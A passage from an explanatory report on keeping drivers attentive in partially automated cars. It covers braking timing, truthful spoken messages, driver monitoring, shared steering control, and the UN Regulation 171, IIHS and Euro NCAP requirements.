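Every driving mode should start braking early enough for the driver to notice if the car doesn't brake and still avoid a crash. The earlier calculations for the truck can be turned into a limit. Let *c* be the closing speed, *r* the time the driver takes to respond after the car misses its usual braking point, and *b* the hardest braking the design should demand of her. The car must then normally start to brake at a time-to-collision of at least

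*r* + *c*/(2*b*)

UN Regulation 171 offers a possible value for *b*, because it defines a risk of imminent collision as one that braking below 5 m/s² can't avoid. With that value and a response time of 1.5 seconds, the limits are as follows:

| Situation | Closing speed | Latest usual braking point |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 100 km/h, truck at 60 km/h | 40 km/h | 2.6 s |
| Car at 70 km/h, stationary vehicle | 70 km/h | 3.4 s |
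| Car at 100 km/h, stationary vehicle | 100 km/h | 4.3 s |

A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond needs another second in each case. Ma and Zhang's aggressive car, which started braking at 2.5 seconds, would narrowly fail the first test even with the quicker driver. In the table, the required time grows with closing speed, so a single time-to-collision setting can't suit every situation.

The formula assumes that the driver brakes. On the Volvo track, 49 of the 55 drivers who avoided the object steered around it without braking, which can take less distance than stopping. They had an empty lane beside them, which a driver in traffic may not have.

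A gentler, more predictable car may also make drivers trust it too much. According to UN Regulation 171, better systems are likely to lead drivers to supervise less. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers might steer more often, and trust the car less, if it kept its lane less precisely. But making a car drive worse to keep its driver attentive would add errors for her to catch, and it might lead her to switch off a helpful system. Early braking also does little for a driver who keeps expecting the car to act until it crashes, so it can't be the only safeguard.

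### Keep speech truthful about what the car has detected

The car's messages should help drivers recognise when the car may not act. Many drivers don't know when this is. The Department for Transport cites a survey of more than 700 people in which only 9% knew that Tesla's Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. A truthful message should also distinguish between detecting something and responding to it. "Truck ahead" should mean only that the car has detected the truck, and "Slowing for truck" that it has started to brake.

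A warning about uncertainty should state what is uncertain and what the driver should do, for example "Lane markings unclear, be ready to steer". The review describes a study in which drivers responded more safely when they learned about the shape and layout of the road before taking over. Accurate information can also make trust more stable. In one of the Japanese experiments, drivers who had received detailed information about failures beforehand lost less trust after the car reached a known limit, but the information did not help after a malfunction.

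There is evidence against relying on words, though. The Volvo drivers had received written instructions or classroom training about the car's limits, but 28% still crashed. Another study in the review found that spoken messages did not improve drivers' awareness of the situation, and its researchers advised against using speech for this. Like explanations, warnings about uncertainty can't alert drivers to a truck that the sensors have missed, and drivers may stop listening if the car gives these warnings on every road.

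Speech is more useful for manoeuvres that the car plans itself, because it can announce them in advance. In a test-track study in the review, the car instead announced a lane change by tilting its body slightly. Two seconds' notice suited participants, giving them about four seconds between the start of the announcement and the lane change. That may be enough for a driver who is already watching the mirrors. However, the study measured how useful people found the signal, so it doesn't show that they would have stopped a dangerous lane change in time.

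Before adding any message, a manufacturer should run the test proposed earlier, in which the car announces the truck but does not brake.

### Monitor attention separately from takeovers

A driver who never takes over may be supervising well or not at all, so the car needs another measure of supervision. Eye-tracking cameras can provide early evidence. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise a further analysis of the Volvo drivers, which linked crashing to three behaviours during the first 30 minutes: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. Looking at the road too little was the most common, seen in 70% of those who crashed.

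The link suggests that monitoring could do more than trigger reminders. If a driver is slow to respond to several reminders in a row, the car could increase its following distance and stop offering lane changes. It would then drive more cautiously when the driver is inattentive, whereas the trust-based adaptation described earlier could make it drive more boldly for the same driver. The Department for Transport cites a simulator study that similarly recommends slowing down or changing lanes when the driver's performance declines.

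However, cameras can't tell whether a driver understands what she is looking at. All 21 Volvo drivers who crashed had their eyes on the object. UN Regulation 171 acknowledges that monitoring systems can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly assess cognitive disengagement. They might miss the kind of decline found in a simulator experiment described in the review. As the drive went on, people supervising Level 2 automation got worse at telling hazardously stopped vehicles from safely stopped ones, and reported more hazards that weren't there. People driving manually reported fewer of these false hazards over time.

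Other evidence is less discouraging. In one study in the review, Tesla owners using Autopilot kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time. Several on-road studies also found that drivers were about as engaged when using Level 2 systems as when driving manually, although the participants were new to the technology and may have found it interesting. But *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers responded to hazards later, and with a lower time-to-collision, when supervising than when driving.

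Measuring brain activity might reveal more about what a driver is thinking, and one simulator study in the review recommends it. However, it requires electrodes on the scalp, which the review describes as impractical for daily use and potentially intrusive. Simpler monitoring can mistakenly remind drivers to hold the wheel, and one driver told Nordhoff that the system would switch itself off even with a hand resting on the wheel. A false detection of inattention can therefore cause a takeover, which monitoring is supposed to make safer. Combining hand and eye measurements before disabling the system should make this less common.

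### Let drivers correct the car without switching it off

A driver passing a cyclist may want half a metre more room than the car is leaving. If turning the wheel slightly switches off the steering assistance, she has to take over completely to make a small correction, then turn the system back on. With shared steering control, the car adds her input to its own, moves over, and keeps steering when she relaxes her grip. Small corrections like this could replace many unneeded takeovers without discouraging needed ones.

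They could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Department for Transport describes drivers who unknowingly switched off the automation by turning the wheel slightly or bumping the cruise control lever. They thought the car was still driving, so nobody was steering for a few seconds. In another study it covers, only 10% of participants correctly understood both the car's modes and who was responsible for what in each. If a light touch on the wheel did not change the mode, drivers would have fewer changes to keep track of.

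But shared control can make it less clear who is driving, and the Texas crash shows how far a driver can override the system while it is engaged. Limiting the accelerator would create another problem, because a driver may need full power to get out of danger. UN Regulation 171 describes these systems as assisting "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time".

A reasonable compromise is to treat small and large inputs differently. A brief push on the wheel or pedal would adjust the car's driving and leave the system on. A large or sustained push would turn the system off, with a clear sound and display so that the driver knows she now has to steer and brake herself. Braking should always stop the system from accelerating immediately. These measures might not have helped in Texas, especially if the driver was unconscious.

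Manufacturers should report corrections separately from takeovers. Otherwise, a new software version could appear to halve takeovers even though drivers object just as often, because the manufacturer now records some of their objections as corrections.

### What rules and ratings require

UN Regulation 171 covers several of these steps. It took effect in September 2024, and 61 countries and other parties apply it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The regulation's introduction calls for the car to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, whether her eyes are on the road, or both. If she seems disengaged, the car must give distinct warnings, and if she does not respond, it must stop completely. Manufacturers must supply enough information for drivers to supervise the system and should avoid marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading.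 Approval involves an audit, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars already in use.

Regulators have since allowed the cars to do more. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes a first series of amendments, now adopted, that covers manoeuvres the car starts by itself and lets some systems operate without asking the driver to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a second series. Countries normally have six months to object after the UN notifies them of an amendment, so the second series was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a separate proposal from April 2026 that would allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads.

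The second series lets a car overtake without asking the driver to confirm, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). The driver may take her hands off the wheel only on motorways, and the car checks that she is looking ahead. ETSC objects that a driver who is looking at the road may still not be ready to act, as the Volvo experiments found. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but worried that the new permissions bring these systems too close to automated driving.

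The driver remains legally responsible for manoeuvres that she neither started nor confirmed. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that blame should take account of what a driver can do, since long periods of supervision impair the ability to take back control. Advance notice therefore matters more as cars start more manoeuvres by themselves, because a driver who learns of a lane change only when it begins has little chance to prevent it.

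The United States relies more on action after cars go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate and order recalls. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. ETSC wants a European agency with similar powers to investigate crashes. Acting after sale can catch problems that approval tests miss, but people may be hurt before anyone notices a pattern.

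Safety ratings can require more than the law does. IIHS began rating the safeguards on Level 2 systems in March 2024, and 11 of the first 14 systems received its lowest grade. Its criteria include monitoring both gaze and hands, escalating alerts quickly, and not discouraging the driver from steering. They also require the driver to start or confirm every automated lane change, which the second series of UN amendments does not. Euro NCAP, Europe's main car safety rating programme, has scored assistance and driver engagement separately and capped that part of a car's rating at the lower of the two scores. In 2020, Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for engagement, so better automation alone could not have raised that part of its rating. China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard in September 2025 that would also require monitoring both hands and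 eyes.

The research behind such rules is still limited in places. Only one of the 59 studies in the Department for Transport's review took place in the UK, and many had small samples. The review recommends clearer displays, combined sound and visual alerts, and better driver monitoring, but says the studies did not provide detailed designs for them. It also warns policymakers against relying too heavily on existing Level 2 research when writing rules for cars that start manoeuvres by themselves, because those cars change what the driver has to watch for.
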